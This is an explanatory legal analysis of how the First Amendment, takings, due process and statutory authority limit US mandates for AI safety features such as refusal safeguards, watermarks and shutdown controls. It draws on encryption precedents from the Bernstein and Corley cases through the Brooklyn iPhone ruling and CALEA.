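# Legal limits on government mandates for safety features in AI systems

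## What the mandates require and which legal limits apply

A safety-feature mandate legally requires a developer to build a particular protective function into an AI system, such as a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests or a control that lets the company switch a model off. In the United States, state legislatures have written most of these mandates. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a comprehensive safety and transparency law for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. In November 2026, California's government recommended going further, with mandatory safety standards and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety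 framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals have no legal force.

The US Constitution limits what such laws can demand. Courts read the First Amendment to protect the choice to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak, so they view a law that forces a company to express something (compelled speech) with much the same suspicion as censorship. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments also guarantee due process, which broadly means clear rules and fair procedure. Courts have reviewed few AI laws so far, and much of the argument about them relies on earlier disputes over encryption and locked phones.

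### Four kinds of duty

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom*, 2025), requires a refusal safeguard for companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company can choose how to meet the requirement, for example by retraining the model, filtering its output, or both.

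A provenance mark is information attached to AI-generated content to show where it came from. It can be a label that people can see, or a watermark or metadata that only machines can read. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) of 2024 requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden mark identifying the provider and the system, and to offer users the option of a visible label.

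Lawmakers also require public disclosure, which doesn't change the model itself. Courts have far more experience with disclosure than with the other duties. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) lists what the summary must cover, including the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material.

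No US law required a shutdown control in July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, developers would have had to build the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" before training began. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

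### Four ways to impose a duty

The same switch can reach a company by several routes, and the route decides what the company can attack in court.

A state legislature does not need Congress's permission to pass a statute, so a company challenging one must show that federal law preempts it or that it violates the Constitution. This is why disputes over California's AI statutes have quickly turned to free speech.

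A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency holds a vast power. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that, under this doctrine and the rest of administrative law, any agency will need new legislation before it can license AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide such authorization for shutdown controls by directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to write the rule within 90 days.

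Agencies can also act against a single company by letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The letter rested on export-control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two weak points. First, the regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. Second, a person who prompts a model never sees its weights or code, so it is a stretch to call the exchange a "release"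 of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after the letter arrived, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The disagreement is about how to read an export statute and its regulations, and hardly involves the Constitution.

Courts can also impose duties. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI cited it in asking judges to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in the best-known case by writing new software. No legislature had voted for that duty, which a judge would have imposed on one company for one investigation.

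Finally, the government can seek contract terms as a customer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Anthropic's contract barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). A company can ordinarily refuse a buyer's terms and lose the sale, which raises few constitutional issues. That changes when the government threatens to punish the refusal or override it. Hegseth made such a threat in February, citing the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for directing private industry. The dispute then concerned the reach of that statute as well as the contract terms.

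### The order in which a court proceeds

Courts first consider whether the law authorizes the government's demand. If it doesn't, the demand fails and the court need not rule on free speech, so judges prefer to decide a case on a statute where they can. A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York decided one of the iPhone cases this way, refusing the request after finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer."

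If the government has authority, the court must decide whether the mandate compels speech or merely regulates a product. A rule that cars must have brakes compels no speech. An AI model is harder to classify because its output is largely words and pictures. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this output is protected speech. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026) applies *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) to the way Anthropic trains Claude. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites, which it called "pure speech" even though the designer would sell them. But Özden also notes that the precedent is limited because both sides had agreed in advance that the websites were expressive, so the justices never had to say what makes a product expressive. An AI company could not count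 on the government to concede that its product is expressive.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They reason that courts have tended to consider how functional a piece of software is, and that a file that only instructs a machine communicates little to anyone. They also expect the amendment to protect text that people create with a model, without giving the model its own speech rights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought against a chatbot company after her son's death, a Florida district court refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. The parties then settled, so the ruling shows only how one trial judge saw the question at an early stage.

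How far free-speech limits apply probably depends on the type of mandate. A disclosure law compels speech on any view, because it makes a company publish words. FIRE (2026), a free-speech advocacy group, argues that compulsory labels on AI content turn developers and users into government mouthpieces, and Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, also treats watermarks as compelled speech. The compelled-speech argument is more persuasive for a visible label than for metadata that no person will read. A refusal safeguard compels no particular statement, apart from things like the crisis-line notice, but it controls what the model may say. A shutdown control has the least to do with expression, although shutting a system down would cut users off from a tool they speak with. The law has generally been moving in the companies' favor. *From Gods to Google*, by Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues,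 traces how compelled-speech claims spread through cases about churches and internet platforms until they threatened many kinds of technology laws.

### The tests for speech

After classifying the mandate, the court picks a level of scrutiny, which sets how strong a justification the government must give for the law. If the law burdens no speech, the government only has to show a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) says this lenient test applies even to some disclosure rules, when they concern conduct that the government already regulates.

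Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass and the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests," and laws rarely survive. Colorado recently failed this test with a law that made social media platforms give minors notices about alleged health effects. Although the law was meant to protect children, the judge in *NetChoice v. Weiser* blocked it because the state had not tailored it narrowly enough (Calvert, 2026, *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*).

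One of the two forms of intermediate scrutiny, named after *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man burned his draft card in protest, is for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. The government must have the constitutional power to pass the law, the law must further a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must burden speech no more than that interest requires. Courts apply the last requirement loosely, and laws usually pass. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold a statute that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. If a court found that a mandate for shutdown controls burdened speech at all, the government would want this test. The test fits a refusal mandate less well, since a law that names the topics a model must avoid is hard to describe as unrelated to content.

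The other form comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electric utility. It governs commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a sale or closely relates to one. If the speech is truthful and concerns lawful activity, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. Under the last requirement, a judge can ask whether a shorter or vaguer disclosure would have been enough. Courts have upheld some laws under this test and struck down others.

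Zauderer review, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient of the speech tests. It allows the government to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws under this test and have applied it to warnings about cigarettes and cell phone radiation. Its scope is disputed, particularly since the Supreme Court's decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). Sokhansanj and Arnold stress that, in practice, the same disclosure requirement can be much more or less likely to be upheld depending on how the judge classifies it.

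### Property, procedure and remedies

A company that loses the speech argument can still argue that a mandate takes its property or denies it due process. A taking occurs when the government appropriates private property, or regulates it so severely that the rule amounts to appropriation. A developer might claim that an order to stop running a model it spent billions to train is a taking. Due process requires that a law be clear enough for people to tell what it forbids, that the government normally give notice and a hearing before it deprives someone of property, and that it not act arbitrarily. Mark and Scher think the rule against arbitrary action poses little danger to AI licensing, and that the requirement of fair procedure poses more.

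The remedy depends on the claim. A successful takings claim ordinarily brings money, and the law stays in force. In a speech case, the challenger can win a preliminary injunction, which suspends the law while the case continues, by showing among other things that it will probably succeed. Denying that injunction does not settle whether the law is valid, so the validity of AB 2013 remains undecided after a judge declined to suspend it in March 2026. The scope of the challenge also matters, since a facial challenge targets a law in all or most of its uses, while an as-applied challenge targets only its use against one party. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder by requiring lower courts to consider a law's full range of uses.

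Companies often cannot wait for any of this. Rozenshtein expects that a developer under a Defense Production Act order would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The government may also back down first. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), 18 days after the letter and one week after a legal-technology company sued over it.

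### Why the evidence comes from encryption

Governments told companies to write or alter code long before chatbots existed, and the resulting disputes are the closest thing to precedent for AI safety mandates. A major difference is that the encryption and phone-unlocking demands would have removed or weakened a protection, while the AI mandates add one.

The Clipper Chip was a 1990s federal plan for encrypted telephones to which the government would hold spare keys. It collapsed after the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the key system in 1994. The law firm Jones Walker concludes that weakening a security design for one purpose weakens it for every purpose, and Apple's resistance in 2016 rested on similar reasoning. A developer legally required to install a self-harm filter cannot easily argue that the filter makes its users less safe. It can object to the cost, to a model that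 refuses too much, or to having to adopt the state's view of what is harmful, but these are weaker grounds for showing that a burden is unreasonable.

Whether a judge may order a company to write code that Congress never asked for depends much less on what the code does. The same is true of whether writing code counts as speech, since the First Amendment protects speakers even against compelled messages that most people would welcome.

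Some AI disputes, like older technology disputes, involve government demands to remove a protection. The Pentagon would have done this if it had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, and Rozenshtein calls the iPhone cases the closest analogy to that demand. Shutdown controls are an intermediate case because they add a safeguard, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the government could order its use, which gives officials some control over a private product. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) similarly required telephone carriers to build in the ability to carry out lawful wiretaps.

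## The encryption export cases and whether code is speech

In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software much as it controlled the export of weapons. Anyone who wanted to publish an encryption program where foreigners could get it, which included almost anywhere on the internet, needed a license first. Three people who wanted to share their code sued, and judges had to decide whether a computer program counts as speech.

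### Licenses to publish

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing source code (the text a programmer writes) from the book. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial judge in Washington upheld the restriction because he thought it served national security and had nothing to do with Karn's message. He did so even though, as the Second Circuit later described his ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), he assumed, without deciding, that source code with English comments is speech.

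Daniel Bernstein got further. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, along with instructions and an academic paper about it. In June 1995, after he sued, the State Department told him that its rules restricted the code and the instructions but not the paper. He argued that the rules kept him from teaching his own algorithm or discussing it at conferences. A trial judge agreed with him in 1996, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, by two votes to one in May 1999. The lead opinion, Judge Betty Fletcher's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), treated the rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts distrust even more than punishment after the fact. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes her objection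 that officials could "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review."

Fletcher did not hold that all code is speech. She relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because neither side had shown how people use it to communicate. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but noted that source code also controls computers, and that in this respect the First Amendment does not protect it. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool.

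On September 30, 1999, less than five months after Bernstein's victory, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges could rehear the case. The court later dropped the rehearing as moot, so no new opinion replaced the panel's. A withdrawn opinion does not bind any court, including trial courts in the Ninth Circuit. Lawyers can still quote Fletcher's reasoning, but judges may ignore it. The Third Circuit still found the withdrawn opinion "illuminating" in a 2026 opinion on gun files, which appears in Flores's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

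*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the export case that remains good law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. The judges agreed that code also performs functions, but thought courts should consider this later, when weighing the government's reasons. They held that intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed. The export suits left no appellate judgment in force against the rules.

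### Corley and what a program does

The next important case concerned DVD encryption, not exports. Movie studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS, and only licensed players had the keys. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators took the keys from a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that unlocks the discs so users can copy the films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about DeCSS and posted the program with it, in both source and object code. He said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in tools primarily designed to get around such protections. A trial judge ordered Corley to take the code down and to stop knowingly linking to other copies.

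The Second Circuit upheld the order in an opinion by Judge Jon Newman, and later courts have repeatedly cited his reasoning.

Newman began by accepting most of Corley's argument. He reasoned that code can't be denied protection because its language is obscure, since a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. It also can't be denied protection because it is a set of instructions, since a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. The test is whether the instructions convey information that a human being can understand. Newman then distinguished a programmer's possible audiences. Commands to the computer are never protected. Communication with the program's user is sometimes protected, but in an earlier case, *Vartuli*, the court had denied protection to a program that gave users instructions on when to trade currency futures, because its sellers told customers to obey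 it without thinking. Communication with other programmers, who can read code and learn from it, counts as speech. According to the evidence before the court, experienced programmers could read even object code.

Corley then argued that if code is like a recipe or a blueprint, courts should protect it just as fully. Newman disagreed because a blueprint produces nothing until someone reads it, understands it and decides to build, whereas a program can act at the click of a mouse. Code therefore has both speech and nonspeech elements, and a court must ask which the government is regulating.

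The level of scrutiny depends on whether the government restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the restriction must pass strict scrutiny. If the government can justify the restriction without reference to content, intermediate scrutiny applies. Newman reasoned that the ban was content-neutral because it covered DeCSS only for its ability to make a computer unlock a disc, and would have covered the program even if no human could read its code. He compared the ban to one on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would not become censorship just because some of the keys had slogans on them.

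The government easily satisfied intermediate scrutiny. Preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted films is a substantial interest. Congress could have punished only people who broke the encryption on discs, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method, and Corley had suggested no narrower way to stop instant worldwide distribution. The court upheld the order against him even though hundreds of websites had begun posting DeCSS at about the same time he did.

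Newman's finding that the law was content-neutral is the easiest step to attack. Corley's lawyers said that Congress had singled out one topic, how to get around CSS, and a program's effects do depend entirely on what is written in it. The finding works in *Corley* because the harm, the opening of a locked disc, can be described without mentioning any idea. But almost any rule about software can be described by its effects, so the same reasoning gives legislators a good deal of room.

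The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had offered a narrower justification, which Newman quoted at length. Kaplan conceded that a program's function stands in for the harm people may do with it. Normally the law punishes the person who does the harm. He thought decryption tools were different because, once released, they spread worldwide in moments and someone is certain to use them. On this view, giving such tools less protection depends on a prediction about what happens after release, and a program whose harms are rarer or slower might deserve more.

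### Functional code and the gun files

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected the slogan "code is speech." Lawyers had used it for twenty-five years to sum up the encryption export cases.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company had settled an earlier dispute, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal post. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to take the company to court if it kept publishing the files for state residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm. The company sued.

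Judge Cheryl Ann Krause, in the opinion that Flores reproduces, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Courts first ask whether the amendment applies at all, which is coverage, and then whether it defeats the law, which is protection. Krause held that code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered, so intermediate scrutiny does not apply to it. She disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code with music, because code often has a purely functional use and a score does not. Borrowing from the law professor Orin Kerr, she pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She also cited rulings on aeronautical charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book.

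In place of a presumption, Krause told judges to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- its purpose
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint contained too little detail for the Third Circuit to decide whether its gun files were speech. The company listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value. It also said the files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores." The trial judge had invited it to add detail, but it declined.

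The company's due process claim also failed. It argued that "may be used" was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use is useless to another. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, perhaps a hard one, and that the law handles hard cases by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A court would probably give the same answer to an AI developer who complains that nobody can tell in advance what its model "may be used" for, although a language model has far more uses than a gun file.

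The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Third Circuit considers code's function at the wrong stage. In the Sixth Circuit, readable code gets First Amendment review, and its function helps the government justify the law. In the Third, function can keep a case from reaching that review, and a plaintiff must explain unfamiliar technology in detail before it can gather evidence. They also cite a D.C. Circuit statement from 2022 that every appeals court to consider the question agreed that code is speech, though the government had conceded the point in that case. A Florida trial court adopted the five-part test within about two weeks of the ruling and denied temporary relief to another plaintiff.

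Blackman and Flores are advocates, and the conflict is somewhat narrower than they make it sound. The Sixth Circuit case involved source code that a professor wrote for teaching, which would probably pass Krause's test as well. The two courts would disagree about code that nobody has shown to have an expressive use. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit's ruling improved technology companies' chances because the court accepted that code can be speech. According to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the justices asked New Jersey for a response after the state had waived its right to file one, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. The Court had not acted on the petition by early December.

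### Model weights

No appeals court has applied these cases to the weights of an AI model. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. Training and inference code resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, because engineers write it in languages such as Python, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses. People don't discuss the trillions of parameters in a model's weights individually.

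Their conclusion is probably right, but it has less support in precedent than they suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel left that question open, in an opinion that has no precedential force, and two years later Judge Newman accepted in *Corley* that object code can be speech. The better argument is that Newman did so because programmers could read the object code in that case. Researchers can still explain only small parts of what a model's weights do. If code is speech because people can read it, weights mostly don't qualify.

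Krause's five questions lead to much the same conclusion. Weights are numbers that people load into a computer and run, and their purpose is to make the computer produce output. But the answer could depend on how the weights are used. A researcher who releases a small model with a paper, so that others can check a claim about its internal structure, is communicating with other researchers in a way that a company shipping the same kind of file inside a product is not.

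A developer might respond that weights do nothing without inference software and expensive chips, just as a gun file does nothing without a printer and plastic. Defense Distributed made this argument about its files, and the Third Circuit did not rule on it. Judge Newman had already rejected a similar argument in *Corley*, holding that a program is not like a blueprint merely because a person must briefly act to run it. Judge Kaplan's reasoning would also weaken the developer's case, because nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them.

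A law that restricted the release of weights would probably survive a challenge based only on the idea that code is speech. The Third Circuit might not apply the First Amendment at all, the Second would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and *Junger* concerned source code rather than weights. The harder objection is that a language model's function is to produce language. Mark and Scher use the example of a skyscraper, whose elevator shafts can be separated from its decoration, at least in theory, while a model's machinery perhaps cannot be separated from its expression. This objection concerns outputs, and it matters most for laws that require a model to refuse requests.

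### Bans and mandates

In each of these cases, someone wanted to publish code and the law restricted publication. A developer challenging a safety-feature mandate objects to having to write code or build a feature. Apple relied on the code cases in 2016 to argue that an order to write software compels speech, but a right to publish code does not readily imply a right to refuse to write it. Bernstein's right to publish Snuffle, for example, would not have excused him from a law requiring a lock on a product he sold.

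If a court held that all code is speech, it might still have to apply compelled-speech review to a mandate to write code. But judges protected code because programmers use it to communicate with one another, and that reason fits a mandate badly. A company that installs a self-harm filter on its own servers is communicating with a computer, which Newman said is never protected. Many mandates also let developers decide what code to write. California's companion chatbot law, for example, lets the company choose how to prevent self-harm content, so its engineers are not repeating the state's words.

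The export cases apply more directly when a legislature enforces a safeguard by controlling release. A rule that nobody may publish a model's weights until an agency has approved the model's safeguards is a licensing scheme, and for a developer that gives its weights away, it is much like the one Bernstein fought. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such rules if the procedure protects applicants. As Fletcher described them, the encryption rules let officials delay a decision indefinitely and gave them no clear criteria. An AI licensing law with a deadline, published standards and an appeal to a judge would avoid both faults.

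## The Brooklyn iPhone ruling and the need for a statute

The encryption export rules stopped people from publishing code. In October 2015, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn sought an order closer to a mandate, which would have required Apple to work on one of its own products, an iPhone. The judge refused mainly because no statute required that work, and did not have to consider the First Amendment.

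### Jun Feng's phone

In June 2014, drug agents investigating a methamphetamine ring searched Jun Feng's home in Queens and seized an iPhone 5s. They waited until July 2015 to get a warrant to search the phone, and then neither they nor the FBI could get past its passcode. Guessing was risky because an owner can set an iPhone to erase its data after several wrong attempts, and nobody can tell from a locked phone whether that setting is on.

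The phone ran iOS 7, and Apple's technicians could bypass the passcode and copy some of the data on versions of the operating system before iOS 8. Apple had done this at least 70 times, and it gave investigators suggested wording for the court orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (2016) recounts that Apple offered to schedule the work on Feng's phone within one to two weeks. Apple's lawyer later told the court that the work itself took several hours.

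On October 8, 2015, the government applied for an order under the All Writs Act. Judges usually grant these requests after hearing only from the government, but Magistrate Judge James Orenstein published his doubts the next day and invited Apple to respond. (Magistrate judges handle warrants and other preliminary matters for the federal trial courts.) Apple (2015) agreed with his doubts. It said it had complied with earlier orders because they arrived already signed, from proceedings in which it had no part. It compared the request to making a safe manufacturer travel around the country unlocking safes for the government.

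Feng pleaded guilty on October 29, less than three weeks before his trial. Prosecutors still wanted the phone because it might identify his suppliers and customers. In February 2016, Apple told Orenstein about similar demands across the country, including a new California order requiring it to write software for the San Bernardino attacker's phone. Orenstein counted a dozen pending disputes. He denied the Brooklyn application on February 29.

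### What the All Writs Act allows

Under the Act, an order must aid the court's jurisdiction, be necessary or appropriate for that purpose, and be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." A judge may still refuse to issue an order that meets all three conditions.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court's permission to use pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialed from a telephone. The court also told the telephone company to provide the lines and technical help the agents needed. The Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four. Judges now take three factors from the decision:

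- **Closeness:** how closely the company is connected to the crime or the investigation.
- **Burden:** whether the order would burden the company unreasonably.
- **Necessity:** whether the government needs the company's help.

Orenstein (2016) explained in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* that unlocking the phone would clearly aid the court's jurisdiction, because it would help carry out the court's own warrant. He also accepted that the order was necessary or appropriate under the Act. The dispute was about the Act's "usages and principles" requirement. Everyone agreed that the Act lets judges fill gaps that Congress has left. The government thought a judge could issue any order that no statute prohibits, expressly or by implication, while Apple thought a judge could not issue one that Congress had considered and declined to authorize.

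Orenstein agreed with Apple. He reasoned that if Congress had meant to allow every order that is not illegal, it could have written "agreeable to the law," so the extra words must add something. He imagined a president asking for the power to compel companies like Apple, and every member of Congress voting no. On the government's reading, a judge could grant the power anyway, since voting down a bill prohibits nothing. To prevent that, Congress would have to pass a ban, which the president could veto. Orenstein doubted that this reading would be constitutional, because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. When a statute has two plausible readings, courts prefer the one that avoids such doubts.

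He also thought the history showed that Congress had not overlooked the issue. The FBI had briefed Congress in 2009 on its trouble accessing data, and in 2015 the bureau's director joined the deputy attorney general in asking the Senate for legislation. But on the day prosecutors applied for the Feng order, the director told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation at the time. Orenstein concluded that the government would rather get the power from judges in closed proceedings than risk losing an open debate.

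The Department of Justice replied that bills Congress never passed are not law. Members may fail to pass a bill because they think existing powers are enough or because they can't agree. In *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966), the Supreme Court refused to infer from failed bills that Congress had narrowed the courts' power under the All Writs Act. The department also pointed out that the Court approved the order in *New York Telephone* even though Congress had already passed a wiretap statute that did not cover pen registers.

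The government had the stronger argument on precedent. The history Orenstein recounts also weakens his inference, because it includes three bills from 2015 that would have barred the government from forcing companies to give this kind of help. Congress didn't pass those either, so its inaction supports neither side.

His wider point holds up better. The government's arguments fit every locked iPhone for which it had a warrant, so a judge who accepted them would in effect be making a general rule, which is a legislature's job. The Supreme Court has since moved toward his position in cases about agency power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court counted it against the Environmental Protection Agency that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a program like the one the agency had adopted.

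### Closeness, burden and necessity

Orenstein added that he would have refused the order even if the Act allowed it.

The telephone company owned the lines that the gamblers were using, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. Apple had sold Feng a phone and had nothing to do with his crimes. The government argued that Apple was still involved because it had licensed the phone's software to him rather than selling it. Orenstein answered that more and more products contain licensed software, so this theory would eventually let the government conscript the maker of almost anything. He also thought Apple was declining to help with the investigation, not obstructing it.

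The judge accepted that unlocking one old phone took little work, but he also considered the 70 earlier requests, the dozen pending ones, the likelihood of harder requests for newer phones, and Apple's interest in selling phones that customers trust. The telephone company had used pen registers to check its billing and detect fraud, whereas Apple had no reason of its own to break its locks.

Orenstein tested whether the government's theory had a limit by asking whether a judge could use the Act to make a drug company supply lethal injection drugs if the company objected to the death penalty. The government called the question inflammatory and later wrote that the answer would depend on the facts. He took this response as a further reason to think the burden unreasonable.

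The government had contradicted itself on whether Apple's help was necessary. Three months before applying for the Feng order, prosecutors in another Brooklyn case had said that Homeland Security had software that could get past an iPhone's passcode. In the Feng case, the government said that only Apple could do this without risking the data. Orenstein decided that he could not rely on either statement.

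### How the case ended

The government took its application to Margo Brodie, the district judge in Feng's criminal case, and asked her to decide it afresh. Apple (2016) argued that she should overturn Orenstein only if he had clearly erred or misread the law. She never had to choose. On April 22, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told her that "an individual" had provided the passcode the evening before, and that agents had used it to open the phone. Techdirt's *DOJ Drops Other Big Case Over iPhone Encryption*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, identified the individual as Feng, who had earlier claimed to have forgotten the code. Brodie denied the application as moot three days later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc.*

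So no higher court reviewed Orenstein's reasoning. A magistrate judge's ruling binds no other court, and Orenstein expected his to have only "some precedential value." By contrast, a 2014 decision from the federal court in Manhattan held that the Act allows an order telling a phone's manufacturer to try to unlock it. Apple called this a misreading of *New York Telephone* and argued that the many earlier orders against the company deserved little weight because judges had signed them without hearing any opposition. The Brooklyn opinion has the advantage of full argument from both sides. A judge who rejected its account of congressional silence could still adopt its findings on burden.

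### What Congress wrote in CALEA

Congress has sometimes required companies to build in a capability, as CALEA did for wiretaps on telephone networks. Section 1002(b) of title 47 of the US Code limits that duty:

- CALEA does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design, or to prohibit a company from adopting a feature.
- "Information services," which include electronic messaging and online storage, are exempt from the capability requirements.
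- A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

A carrier may therefore sell encryption that it cannot break itself.

Both sides in Brooklyn agreed that CALEA did not require Apple to unlock Feng's phone. The government's reason was that the law covers carriers and communications in transit, not data stored on a device. Orenstein thought Congress had set the limit deliberately. He noted that other statutes deal with stored records but none makes a phone manufacturer help with a search, and that Apple's iTunes and iMessage services fit the definition of an information service. He called the question close. The government answered persuasively that it wanted Apple's help because Apple had made the phone, so the company's music store was irrelevant.

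CALEA shows that a mandate is easier to defend when a statute supports it. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the law to broadband providers and some internet calling services. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the extension 2–1 in *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006). The FCC relied on a clause in CALEA that let it treat a provider as a carrier if its service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service.

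### Televisions and video recorders

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required television sets with screens of 13 inches or more to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programs by their rating. The chip works only if programs carry ratings, and a law forcing broadcasters to rate their own shows would have invited a compelled-speech challenge. Congress avoided that challenge by leaving the ratings formally voluntary. It told the FCC to produce guidelines if the industry did not devise a rating system within a year, and the industry devised one.

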